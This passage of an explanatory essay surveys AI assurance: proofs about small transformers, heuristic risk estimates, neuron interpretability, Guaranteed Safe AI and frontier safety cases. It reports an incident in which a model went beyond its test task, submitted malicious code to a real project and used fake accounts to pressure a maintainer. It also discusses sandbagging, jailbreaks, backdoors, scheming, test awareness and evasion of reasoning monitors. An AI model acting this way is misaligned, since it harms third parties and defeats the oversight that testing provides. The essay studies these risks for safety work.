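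The first shortcut works because attention produces a weighted average. In the example, 20 and 49 might distract the network from the right answer, but a mixture of the two cannot do more harm than the worse one alone. If the network is right with 20 as the only distractor and with 49 as the only distractor, it is also right when both appear. The proof therefore needs to check only inputs with at most three different values: the largest number, the last number and one other. There are at most 64³ = 262,144 such combinations, and for each one the proof assumes the least favourable order.

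Still shorter proofs consider only two numbers at a time and assume the worst about everything else, which can be far too pessimistic. Suppose one part of a network gives the right answer a lead of 10 points when the last number is small and none when it is large, while another part does the reverse, give or take 1 point. The real lead is always at least 9, but a proof that takes the worst case of each part separately gets 0 − 1 = −1 and can't show that the answer is right. Gross and colleagues avoided much of this loss by adding the second part's average effect to the first part before taking worst cases, which recovers the full 9 points in this example.

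| Proof | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| Three numbers at a time | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Two at a time, with the averaging trick | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Two at a time, without it | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |

The last column gives the number of values someone would still have to measure to describe the network completely, assuming the explanation behind the proof is right. For brute force, that means one score for each of 64 possible answers on each of nearly 17 million inputs.

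The team tried 102 proof strategies: brute force, the three-number proof and 100 shorter ones that applied such tricks in different places. It also tested the approach on 604 more networks that handled different quantities of numbers. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the network and generally gave weaker guarantees. Among proofs of the same length, guarantees tended to be stronger for networks whose attention was closer to the simple pattern in the explanation. A proof can therefore test an explanation. If the explanation leaves out something important, the guarantee based on it will be poor, even if researchers find the explanation convincing.

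### Small errors that might add up

The explanation of attention was very good, with a main pattern about 620 times as strong as the next one. But the network produces that pattern by multiplying four matrices. When the researchers replaced each matrix with a simple approximation and assumed that the leftover errors combined in the worst possible way, the limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless. Multiplying the matrices exactly avoids the problem but makes the proof longer again.

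Larger networks would make this worse. If a signal passes through 100 layers, and each may change its size by up to 1% in a way nobody has explained, the signal could end up 2.7 times as large, because 1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7. If the changes are independent and as likely to be up as down, the total change is usually within about 10%. A proof has to allow for the 2.7-fold increase unless someone can rule it out. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why random errors don't build up, and suggest settling for guarantees about the typical case.

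Their networks also lacked most of what is in a language model. They had one layer, no normalisation steps and none of the blocks of neurons that usually hold most of a transformer's weights. Even in networks this small, the researchers could not shorten the calculation much for the part that copies numbers.

### Estimates that assume independence

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that funded the work on compact proofs, had already proposed a way to reason about the typical case. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, start from a rule that mathematicians often use informally. If we know the probabilities of A and B but have no idea how they are related, we estimate

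P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B)

and revise this if somebody points out a connection. The result is a *heuristic argument*. Like a proof, it reasons from the structure of the problem instead of from a sample, but a later argument can overturn it.

Their main example concerns pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. There are 78,498 primes below a million, so a random number in that range is prime with probability 0.0785. If x and x + 2 are prime independently, we should expect about

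1,000,000 × 0.0785² ≈ 6,160

pairs. But if x is an odd number, so is x + 2, which doubles its chance of being prime. Similar corrections for divisibility by 3, 5 and so on reduce the estimate, and the net effect of all of them is an increase of about 32%, to 8,140. The true number is 8,169.

The same rule gives 6,160 pairs of primes that differ by 1. There is only one such pair, 2 and 3, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. Worse, the rule gives a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many. Christiano and colleagues stress that such probabilities allow for chance but not for a connection that nobody has noticed.

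Christiano and colleagues wanted a program, a *heuristic estimator*, that would take a quantity and a set of arguments about it and return a best guess. Unlike a proof checker, which gives no verdict until it receives a valid proof, the estimator would always give an answer and update it as arguments arrived. A simple candidate takes the midpoint between the best proven lower and upper bounds, but its estimates can be inconsistent. If A and B are each 0 or 1 and nobody can prove more, this program gives each of the four combinations a probability of 1/2, and these add up to 2 instead of 1. Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that a sensible estimator should have, including consistent sums and respect for proofs. In 2022 they knew of no program that had all six.

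A valid argument can make even a good estimator less accurate. Someone who corrected the prime estimate only for odd numbers would raise it from 6,160 to 12,320, which is further from the truth. A company using an estimator to argue that its model was safe could therefore lower the estimated risk by submitting only some of the arguments it knew. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explores a further requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If the arguments it already has imply that its estimate is too low, it should have raised the estimate.

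The main attraction for AI safety is the chance to estimate the probability of outputs too rare to appear in tests. If a model does something disastrous once in a billion uses, a million random tests have only a 0.1% chance of catching it. Christiano and colleagues give a similar problem from cryptography. The function SHA-256 scrambles data into a string of 256 bits, and nobody could try all 2²⁵⁶ possible 256-bit inputs to see whether any produces all zeros. But if the output bits behave like independent coin tosses, each input has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance, and the probability that at least one produces all zeros is about 63%.

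In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center tried to estimate the probabilities of rare outputs in small language models. One approach searched for inputs that produced the output and then corrected the estimate for having favored those inputs, much as the developers of ACAS X did when they simulated dangerous encounters more often than they occur. The other extrapolated from the model's scores on ordinary inputs. The search gave better estimates than the extrapolation, and both were better than random testing.

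An estimate of this kind would be most likely to mislead in the cases where it would be most useful. A trained model could contain a hidden trigger that causes several unlikely events at once, as the burst duct did in the Nimrod example. Until someone found the trigger, the estimator would keep multiplying the events' small probabilities as if the events were independent.

### Neurons that people can read

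Compact proofs need an explanation of how the network works, and heuristic arguments improve with one. Until recently, many researchers doubted that they could find such an explanation by studying a large network's neurons. For example, a well-known neuron in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to the leading theory, *superposition*, a network that has more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained a second network, often a *sparse autoencoder*, to separate the concepts, and studied that network instead of the original neurons.

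In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the field had misread this evidence. When researchers first studied InceptionV1, an early image classifier, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata reports that after some ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, people can easily interpret 99–100% of them. He makes a similar case for language models, but presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

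Other groups have found supporting evidence. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already reported in January that a model's calculations can be traced with as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features. In November Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires on two subjects with little in common, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the authorship of John's Gospel, but adds the name "John" in both cases. Shone and Dunlap, who did the work at Anthropic, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

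Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), describes neurons as sparse, meaning that only a few matter at a time. In one test on a Qwen model, the researchers kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the parts of each layer that the model had selected and switched off the rest, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same limit on loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed for each token (a word or part of a word) fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest has so many more neurons that the number needed was about 20 times as high. Larger models may therefore take much longer to explain, even if their parts are readable.

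Suppose someone had an accurate description of nearly every neuron. By Dijkstra's formula for programs with many parts, 320 descriptions that are each 99% likely to be right have only about a 4% chance of all being right. A few wrong descriptions may do no harm, since Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But engineers making a safety argument would have to show that the mistakes are harmless for the behaviour they care about.

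The figure of 2.9% is also an average, so the neurons that the researchers switched off may hardly matter for ordinary text but decide the answer to a rare request. Neurons are only part of a transformer. The networks that find the largest of four numbers have no such neurons and rely entirely on attention. People understood their method almost completely, yet the shorter proofs guaranteed only about 70% accuracy for networks that were right more than 99.9% of the time.

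For now, readable neurons are better at revealing problems than at ruling them out. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used them to help an auditor find behaviours deliberately trained into a model. They also found that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested, which are supposed to remove hazardous knowledge, appeared to hide it instead. In a safety case, such findings would be defeaters for the claim that the model no longer has the knowledge.

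The physicist Max Tegmark proposes extracting the algorithm a network has learned and proving properties of that algorithm instead of the network. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, he describes an automated system that studied a network trained to add numbers and wrote the network's algorithm as a Python program. The researchers then used Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, to prove that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training set. People could use the proved program and discard the network. This is promising for tasks that, like addition, have a compact algorithm and an exact definition.

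### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed a framework that can also work when nobody understands the AI. The framework has three components. The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain. The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* supplies a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. As with proof-carrying code, people can check the certificate without trusting whatever produced it.

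In a hypothetical example, an AI controls the gate of a reservoir behind a 10-metre dam. In the world model, rivers raise the water by 0 to 20 cm an hour, and a fully open gate lowers it by 30 cm an hour. The specification is that the water never goes over the dam. At the start of each hour, a simple controller opens the gate fully if the water is above 9.5 metres, and otherwise lets the AI decide.

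If the water is at or below 9.5 metres at the start of an hour, it can reach at most 9.7 metres during that hour. If it starts higher, it falls by at least 10 cm. A level that starts at or below 9.7 metres therefore never rises above 9.7 metres. This invariant is the certificate, and it holds for an AI network of any size.

The world model has to include everything that might happen, which Dalrymple and colleagues call *over-approximation*, but it does not have to predict the weather. If the chance of a faster inflow is at most 1 in 10,000 a year, and everything else in the model is right, the chance of an overflow is also at most 1 in 10,000 a year. Ideally, society would decide collectively what risk to accept.

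Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot provide this kind of assurance. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone could also plant a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing its trigger. But they define a guarantee broadly, to include formal proofs, upper limits on the probability of harm, and estimates of such limits that become reliable only as computing power grows, so two systems could both count as "guaranteed safe" on very different evidence.

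### Objections about the world and about harm

Critics reply that most of the world is much harder to model than a reservoir. There are no complete sets of rules for physics, chemistry and biology, and nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to apply them. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that one type of proposal would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Scientists do not yet know what much of the RNA in the human body does.

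A related criticism is that the proposal's supporters promise a failure rate of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now leads the science and technology work of a British programme based on the proposal, pointed out that the specification can contain probabilities, so the aim is a known limit on the risk. This answers the criticism, but somebody still has to justify the limit. In the reservoir example, the certificate depends on the figure of 20 cm an hour being correct.

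Over-approximation makes that figure easier to defend, but it can also make a safe system impossible to certify. If the engineers allowed for an inflow of 40 cm an hour, the gate could not keep up and no certificate would exist, even if the rivers never rose that fast. The difficulty is much greater when people are part of the system. If a world model allowed a user to react to advice in any way at all, almost every answer would count as unsafe. In a discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one reader asked how anyone could over-approximate human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. The reader also asked how much economically valuable work would be left if such AIs were used only for tasks that people can formally verify. Another commenter called it "risible" to claim that useful over-approximations are feasible, but thought that monitoring systems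 as they run was an excellent idea.

Harm is hard to specify even where the physics is simple. An AI that left the reservoir's gate open forever would satisfy the specification and cut off the town's water. The engineers could add a minimum water level, but they would have to anticipate this and every other harm, such as harm to the fish downstream. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that neither harm nor causation is easy to formalise in general. They point to existing theories of both, and suggest defining harm separately for each use or checking a system against several specifications at once. Experts might agree on a reasonable list of harms for a reservoir, a power grid or a drug supply chain, but they could not do so for a general-purpose assistant, because its developers do not know all its uses.

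Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write formally verified software, but does not think this replaces work on the safety of AI itself. On this view, a developer who built only verified tools instead of generally capable AI could not compete.

### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed these ideas with £59 million. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, the proposal's first author. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so help build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verified "gatekeeper".

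ARIA has since dropped much of this plan. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published in November 2025, Dalrymple said the agency had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the programme because general-purpose models were improving faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to mathematical tools and later cancelled the second phase of the projects on AI in physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme was meant to demonstrate a safer way to provide powerful AI than a general chat service, but the assumption that developers might not make high-risk models openly available had proved wrong.

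Nora Ammann, who took over as director, set out the programme's revised thesis in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. It says timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and shifts the programme's focus to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA is funding eight projects, worth £22 million, to see whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure. They include work on containing AI agents and on code that runs on millions of Android devices. Most of this work applies AI to ordinary programs, for which engineers can already state many of the properties they want.

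The programme still includes work on trained models. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists teams developing formal descriptions of the world, of neural-network controllers and of the certificates that connect them. One kind of certificate, a *Lyapunov function*, works like a measure of stored energy. If engineers can show that the measure always falls until a power grid reaches its normal state, they know that the grid will settle, without following every possible disturbance. For a complicated grid, such a function may be too hard to write by hand, but a computer can train a neural network to represent one. A verifier then has to check that the measure falls in every relevant state. The competition problems in which a second network marks safe states are similar, and had at most six variables.

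The programme is due to end in late 2027. Ammann expects AI agents to do much of the proving without anyone having to trust them blindly, but notes that how much they can help still depends on how reliable and well aligned they are. One open question in the revised thesis is whether the most advanced models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

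## Safety cases for frontier language models

Developers release language models long before anyone can prove much about them. They have to argue that the most capable ones, often called *frontier models*, are safe enough, based on tests, safeguards and what they know of the models' behaviour. Since 2024, researchers and some developers have tried to set out these arguments as safety cases.

### No fixed task, and harm without failure

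A driverless car has one job, so its engineers can list the ways it might hurt someone, decide how reliable each part has to be, and add safeguards around the parts they don't understand. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) place such cars near the low end of a scale that runs from systems with a little AI to systems that are almost all AI. At the high end are general language models that write software, answer customers and do research. These models can attempt nearly anything a person does at a computer.

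Bloomfield and Rushby argue that for many tasks it is hard to specify a correct result or even to check for one. Engineers can require a car to stop at least a metre short of a pedestrian, but nobody can write a similar rule for good advice about a divorce. Developers train models to suppress bad answers, but Bloomfield and Rushby expect this training always to be imperfect, because there are huge numbers of possible defects and each one is rare.

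A model can also do harm by working well. If someone asks how to make a biological weapon, a correct answer is more dangerous than a wrong one, so making a model more accurate can make it less safe. Many dangerous abilities are useful too. Claude found hundreds of errors in open-source libraries while working on proofs that they were safe, and an attacker could have used the same list.

Engineers specify an aircraft's performance before they build it, but developers have to test a language model after training to find out what it can do, as Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026). A company that builds a product on someone else's model has the further problem that the supplier may update the model after the company has finished its safety case.

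### Three kinds of argument

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes arguments about what a model can do, what safeguards stop it from doing, and what it tends to do.

| Argument | Claim | Typical evidence | Weakest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not do the harm even without safeguards | Tests of dangerous skills | The tests may not bring out everything the model can do |
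| Safeguards | The model could help someone do harm, but the safeguards prevent it | Attempts by testers to get round the safeguards; monitoring of users | One trick may defeat all the safeguards |
| Trustworthiness | The model could do harm but will not | Its behaviour in simulated situations | It may behave differently outside the tests |

Inability is the simplest argument and the one developers have relied on most. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a case in which the developer sets red lines for dangerous abilities and shows that the model does not cross them. The paper does not claim that such a case would be sound, even for near-future systems.

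The argument also stops working as models improve. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would help people make biological or similar weapons. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that only trusted testers would at first have its strongest abilities in that area. OpenAI therefore now needs an argument about its safeguards against cyberattacks.

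If a filter blocks 99% of requests for help with an attack, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. If the attack needs ten different answers, and the attacker tries 100 times for each, the chance of getting all ten is only about 1%. Both figures assume that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. But a *jailbreak*, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards, may work for all ten questions, so the attacker may need to find only one. The burst duct in the Nimrod example made it wrong to multiply small probabilities for the same reason.

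Jailbreaks have been a persistent problem. Habli and colleagues report that when British and American government institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, jailbreaks could make it help with potentially harmful requests. Safeguards are even weaker for an open model, because anyone can copy it, remove the safeguards and keep using it after the developer withdraws it.

The claim that a model is trustworthy is the hardest to support. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, says that finding out whether a model will misbehave given the opportunity is a much harder scientific problem than finding out what it can do. AISI has tried methods for the harder problem on three Claude models. A researcher who resigned from Anthropic in 2026 said that nobody yet knew how to align AI reliably, and that existing methods could only "nudge AIs towards better behavior" (Fortune,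 2026).

### An inability argument, claim by claim

Goemans and colleagues, some of whom were at the institute that is now AISI, worked out in detail how a developer could argue that a model cannot cause unacceptable harm through cyberattacks. They used a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence, which serves much the same purpose as GSN but has fewer symbols.

The argument relies on two kinds of step. *Decomposition* splits a claim into parts that together cover it. *Substitution* replaces something hard to measure, such as skill at attacking a power station, with something easier to measure, such as a score on a set of exercises. Each step needs its own justification. The table shows a simplified version of the main chain of claims.

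| Claim | Support | Reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The released model poses no unacceptable cyber risk | Split attacks into familiar and new kinds, and argue about each | None about the split, since every attack is one or the other |
| 2. New kinds of attack pose no unacceptable risk | Monitoring; a procedure for revising the case; a plan for taking the model offline | Harm may happen too fast; the developer has strong reasons not to withdraw a product |
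| 3. The model cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice in attacks on critical infrastructure | Substitute scores on exercises | Governments may keep some methods of attack secret |
| 4. Non-experts with the model score below apprentice level at finding and exploiting software flaws | Test results, compared with people's scores | Evaluators may pick exercises the model does badly; scores may miss how skills combine |
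| 5. The tests brought out the model's full relevant ability | Thorough testing with tools and extra training; independent review | Attackers may have better methods or data; the model may underperform on purpose |

A full case would contain many versions of claim 3, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. Goemans and colleagues recommend testing at least the easiest combinations. They reason that if a model can't help with those, it is unlikely to be a serious concern for the others. This is plausible but not certain, because a model might be little use to a beginner and still save an expert team months of work on one difficult step. Goemans and colleagues also acknowledge that their approach measures gains in skill, not in the number of attacks, so it could miss a model that lets an existing gang attack a hundred targets instead of one.

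The exercises for claim 4 are *capture-the-flag* challenges, in which the player must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A computer can score them easily because the player either finds the text or doesn't. The developer also needs to know how people score without the model.

In an invented example, non-experts solve 10 of 100 challenges and apprentices solve 35, both using only a search engine. With the model's help, non-experts solve 25, so claim 4 appears to hold. A month after release, someone connects the model to better hacking tools, and non-experts using this version solve 40. The model itself hasn't changed, but claim 4 is now false because the original tests did not bring out the model's full ability. If the developer had set a limit of 20 instead of 35, to leave a margin for such surprises, the model would have failed the original test. Goemans and colleagues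 recommend conservative limits for this reason.

To support claim 5, evaluators should keep improving the prompts and tools until further work brings little gain. They should also *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further on examples of the task. This helps against *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly, because training on successful solutions should make the model's ability harder to hide. But it may fail if the examples don't suit the way the model would solve the problem. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging.

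The template treats each claim as either true or false. Goemans and colleagues suggest giving each claim a probability instead, which could make the result look less reassuring. The probabilities of independent claims multiply, as with the parts of Dijkstra's programs, so five claims that are each 90% likely to be true have a 59% chance of all being true. Goemans and colleagues also see no good way to tell when a list of risks is complete, and call this perhaps the core challenge for frontier safety cases.

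Every attack in the template begins with a human attacker, which is an important gap. Goemans and colleagues left attacks by an AI acting on its own for future research because they considered such abilities speculative. Less than two years later, such an attack occurred in AISI's own tests.

### What developers publish, and what the law requires

Habli and colleagues report that Anthropic uses safety cases to carry out its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger safeguards as a model's abilities grow. In 2024 Anthropic published sketches of what parts of future safety cases might look like. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework also considers safety cases, for example to show that the company has adequately reduced the risk of misuse for weapons.

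Developers usually publish a new model with a *system card*, a report that consists mainly of test results and also describes the model's abilities and safeguards. A system card contains plenty of evidence, but readers often have to work out for themselves how it supports the conclusion that the model is safe to release and what would overturn that conclusion.

Anthropic's risk reports are closer to safety cases. In a pilot report in October 2025, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was very low but not completely negligible. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) describes another "sabotage report", which looked at what AI might do without human involvement. In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report and said that its most capable models would not require a pause if developers followed the safeguards in it (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety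 standoff* (2026)). Because that conclusion has stated conditions, a critic can challenge it. But Anthropic both wrote the report about its own models and decides whether the argument is good enough, much as Waymo does with its cars.

The same month, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber abilities. Safety cases should work this way, with a company changing its plans when it cannot make the argument for safety. Other developers publish less. In a comparison summarised by Axios, xAI and Meta had risk-management frameworks but no commitments to safety monitoring, and DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba had published no safety framework.

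Several governments now require some of this material. The sources for the American rules in the table are The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, both from 2026.

| Place | Main requirements for large developers |
|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
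| New York, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | Undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028 |
| European Union | Evaluate models that pose systemic risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents |

Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. A safety framework describes what a company will do for its models in general, whereas a safety case is an argument that one system is safe in a particular use. The EU's voluntary code of practice comes closest to requiring a safety case, since developers who sign it agree to explain why they consider each model's systemic risks acceptable.

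### Claude Mythos 5 attacks a real project

In July 2026 AISI gave several models a capture-the-flag challenge on a simulated network. It ran the challenge 122 times, and in ten of those runs a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%.

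In the worst case, Mythos 5 attempted a *supply-chain attack*, tampering with software that other people's systems rely on. It submitted malicious code to a real project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

AISI had deliberately connected the models to the internet and switched off the safeguards against hacking, so Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising". His point is fair about the safeguards argument, because a test with the safeguards off can't show that they would have failed. But the attacks still matter to the trustworthiness argument, which is about what a model does when nothing stops it. The task was to retrieve data from a simulated network, and nobody had asked Mythos 5 to deceive a stranger.

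Perhaps the model thought the stranger was part of the simulation. In August AISI was not yet sure when the model had understood that it was acting in the real world, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). AISI then rebuilt the situation as a simulation and ran it again. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) that Mythos 5 often did conclude that its targets were simulated, but for invalid reasons. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people.

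This weakens two common kinds of evidence. A developer can't infer that a model will avoid harm just because it can recognise harm in a questionnaire. Monitoring a model's written reasoning is also less useful if the model writes down a bad excuse and acts on it. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other developers, though Mythos 5 was a particularly clear case.

Järviniemi and colleagues' replays were simulations, so a model that suspected it was in one would have been right. They still recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence when a model says it is in a simulation. A model that wrongly concludes this can do real damage, as nearly happened in the original incident.

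Four other incidents had a different cause, a setup mistake in tests that an outside company had built for Anthropic. The company told Claude models that they had no internet access, but the mistake had connected them to it, and the models got into real companies' systems. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A claim that a model has never done something depends on whether the developer has searched the right records.

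### Tests that the model may recognise

Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the drop in attacks, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

How much a clean test record supports a safety case depends on how often the model recognises tests. An untrustworthy model might misbehave in 10% of situations it thinks are real, and never when it recognises a test. If it never recognised tests, it would have less than one chance in a billion of passing 200 of them without misbehaving, so a clean record would be overwhelming evidence against this kind of untrustworthiness. If it recognised 95% of the tests, it would misbehave in only 0.5% of them and have a 37% chance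 of a clean record. A trustworthy model would always have a clean record, so the same 200 results would then favour trustworthiness by a factor of less than three.

Running more tests of the same kind helps only slowly. Making the tests harder to recognise, or studying records of real use, would be better. Evaluation awareness undermines bad results less than good ones, because a model that misbehaves when it detects a test is unlikely to be safer in real use.

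According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), the model showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI therefore needs stronger evidence than before to show that Astra can be trusted. These results aren't evidence that it is untrustworthy, because a model can recognise a test and still behave well for good reasons.

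### Doubts inside the companies

In November 2026, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, according to more than two dozen sources. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

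OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic used Mythos 5 and an unreleased model heavily for its own programming and data generation, and had no plans to release the second model. A safety case that deals only with public release would not cover what such a model might do to the company's own code or to the data used to train later models.

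The sources are anonymous, and their opinions are no substitute for test results that outsiders could examine. But the sources have seen evidence that the public hasn't. In the Nimrod case, too, an internal team warned of danger years before the accident, and managers dismissed its concerns. A good safety case would record the employees' specific reasons for doubt as defeaters, with the company's answers.

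### Does the method fit?

Habli and colleagues, at the University of York, think that safety cases can work for AI if they cover more than the model. Their BIG argument (for "balanced, integrated and grounded") links four smaller ones:

- **Ethics:** who benefits, who bears the risks, and whether that is fair.
- **System:** what could go wrong where people will use the product, and what would prevent it.
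- **Models with one purpose:** whether each has suitable data and meets requirements that come from those hazards.
- **General-purpose models:** whether they have abilities or habits that would be dangerous anywhere, such as hiding their behaviour during tests.

In one medical example, an argument about a hazard changed what the search rewarded. A program learned to recommend doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. Sudden changes of dose can be dangerous, and the program recommended large ones in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for doctors treating the same patients. The researchers gave the program information about changes in dose, added a penalty for large ones and retrained it. It then recommended large changes in 8% of cases, still more than twice the doctors' rate.

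Doing the same for a general-purpose model is harder. For that part of the case, Habli and colleagues adapt an existing scheme of inability, safeguards and trustworthiness, with a further option of relying on credible AI advisers. A hospital can therefore use the BIG argument to see where the developer's evidence belongs in its own safety case, but the argument doesn't make that evidence any stronger.

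In a sharper critique from March 2026, Feakins and colleagues, including Habli, argued that frontier safety cases borrow the name of an established method but leave out much of its practice. Most of these cases assess only whether a finished model is safe to release. They write that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not because the aircraft didn't crash in testing. They want developers to start with hazards and record what they did about each one, from choosing the training data to monitoring the model in use. For example, a developer might train a model to refuse requests about weapons, find that this is imperfect, add another layer of training, and then have a named person accept or reject the remaining risk.

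They also object to how narrowly some researchers define the hazards. One influential framework considers only catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, which would exclude a model that harms its users psychologically by flattering them. They noticed that in the template by Goemans and colleagues, the claim about new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough.

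The Nimrod and seL4 cases support the demand for an early start. But an aircraft engineer can calculate the effect of a thicker beam before anyone builds it, whereas a developer who changes the training data usually has to test the new model to see the effect. Feakins and colleagues cite a training method from OpenAI and Apollo Research that cut *scheming*, the covert pursuit of a model's own goals, from over 10% to under 1%. Those figures also come from tests, so a model that recognises when it is being tested could make the method look better than it is.

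Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. His objection resembles Leveson's worry about confirmation bias. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence about risks, collected throughout development.

A more basic objection is that the method presupposes a designed system. According to Lee and colleagues, who work mainly at Australia's national science agency, traditional safety cases rely on precise specifications, stable designs and known ways of failing, and modern AI has almost none of these. They propose keeping safety cases but updating them continually as developers discover new abilities. Many claims would be comparative, for example that an AI system for assessing government tenders is no riskier than the process it replaces.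 Such a claim is easier to test than a claim of absolute safety, but it gives little reassurance if the old process was unsafe, and that process may never have had a safety case.

Bloomfield and Rushby go further and call aligning opaque models an "intractable problem". They want engineers to stop trying to make the AI itself safe and instead build systems that use it safely, with outside checks, separate compartments and ways to shut down without causing harm. They partly acknowledge the limits of this advice. Checking a general-purpose model's work will often require more AI, and the checker should be different from the model and demonstrably more reliable. They also wrote in October 2025 that the urgent danger came from people using models only a little more powerful than those then available, and that an AI takeover was a remote prospect. The Mythos 5 incident, in which nobody directed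 the attack, makes it harder to set aside the model's own behaviour.

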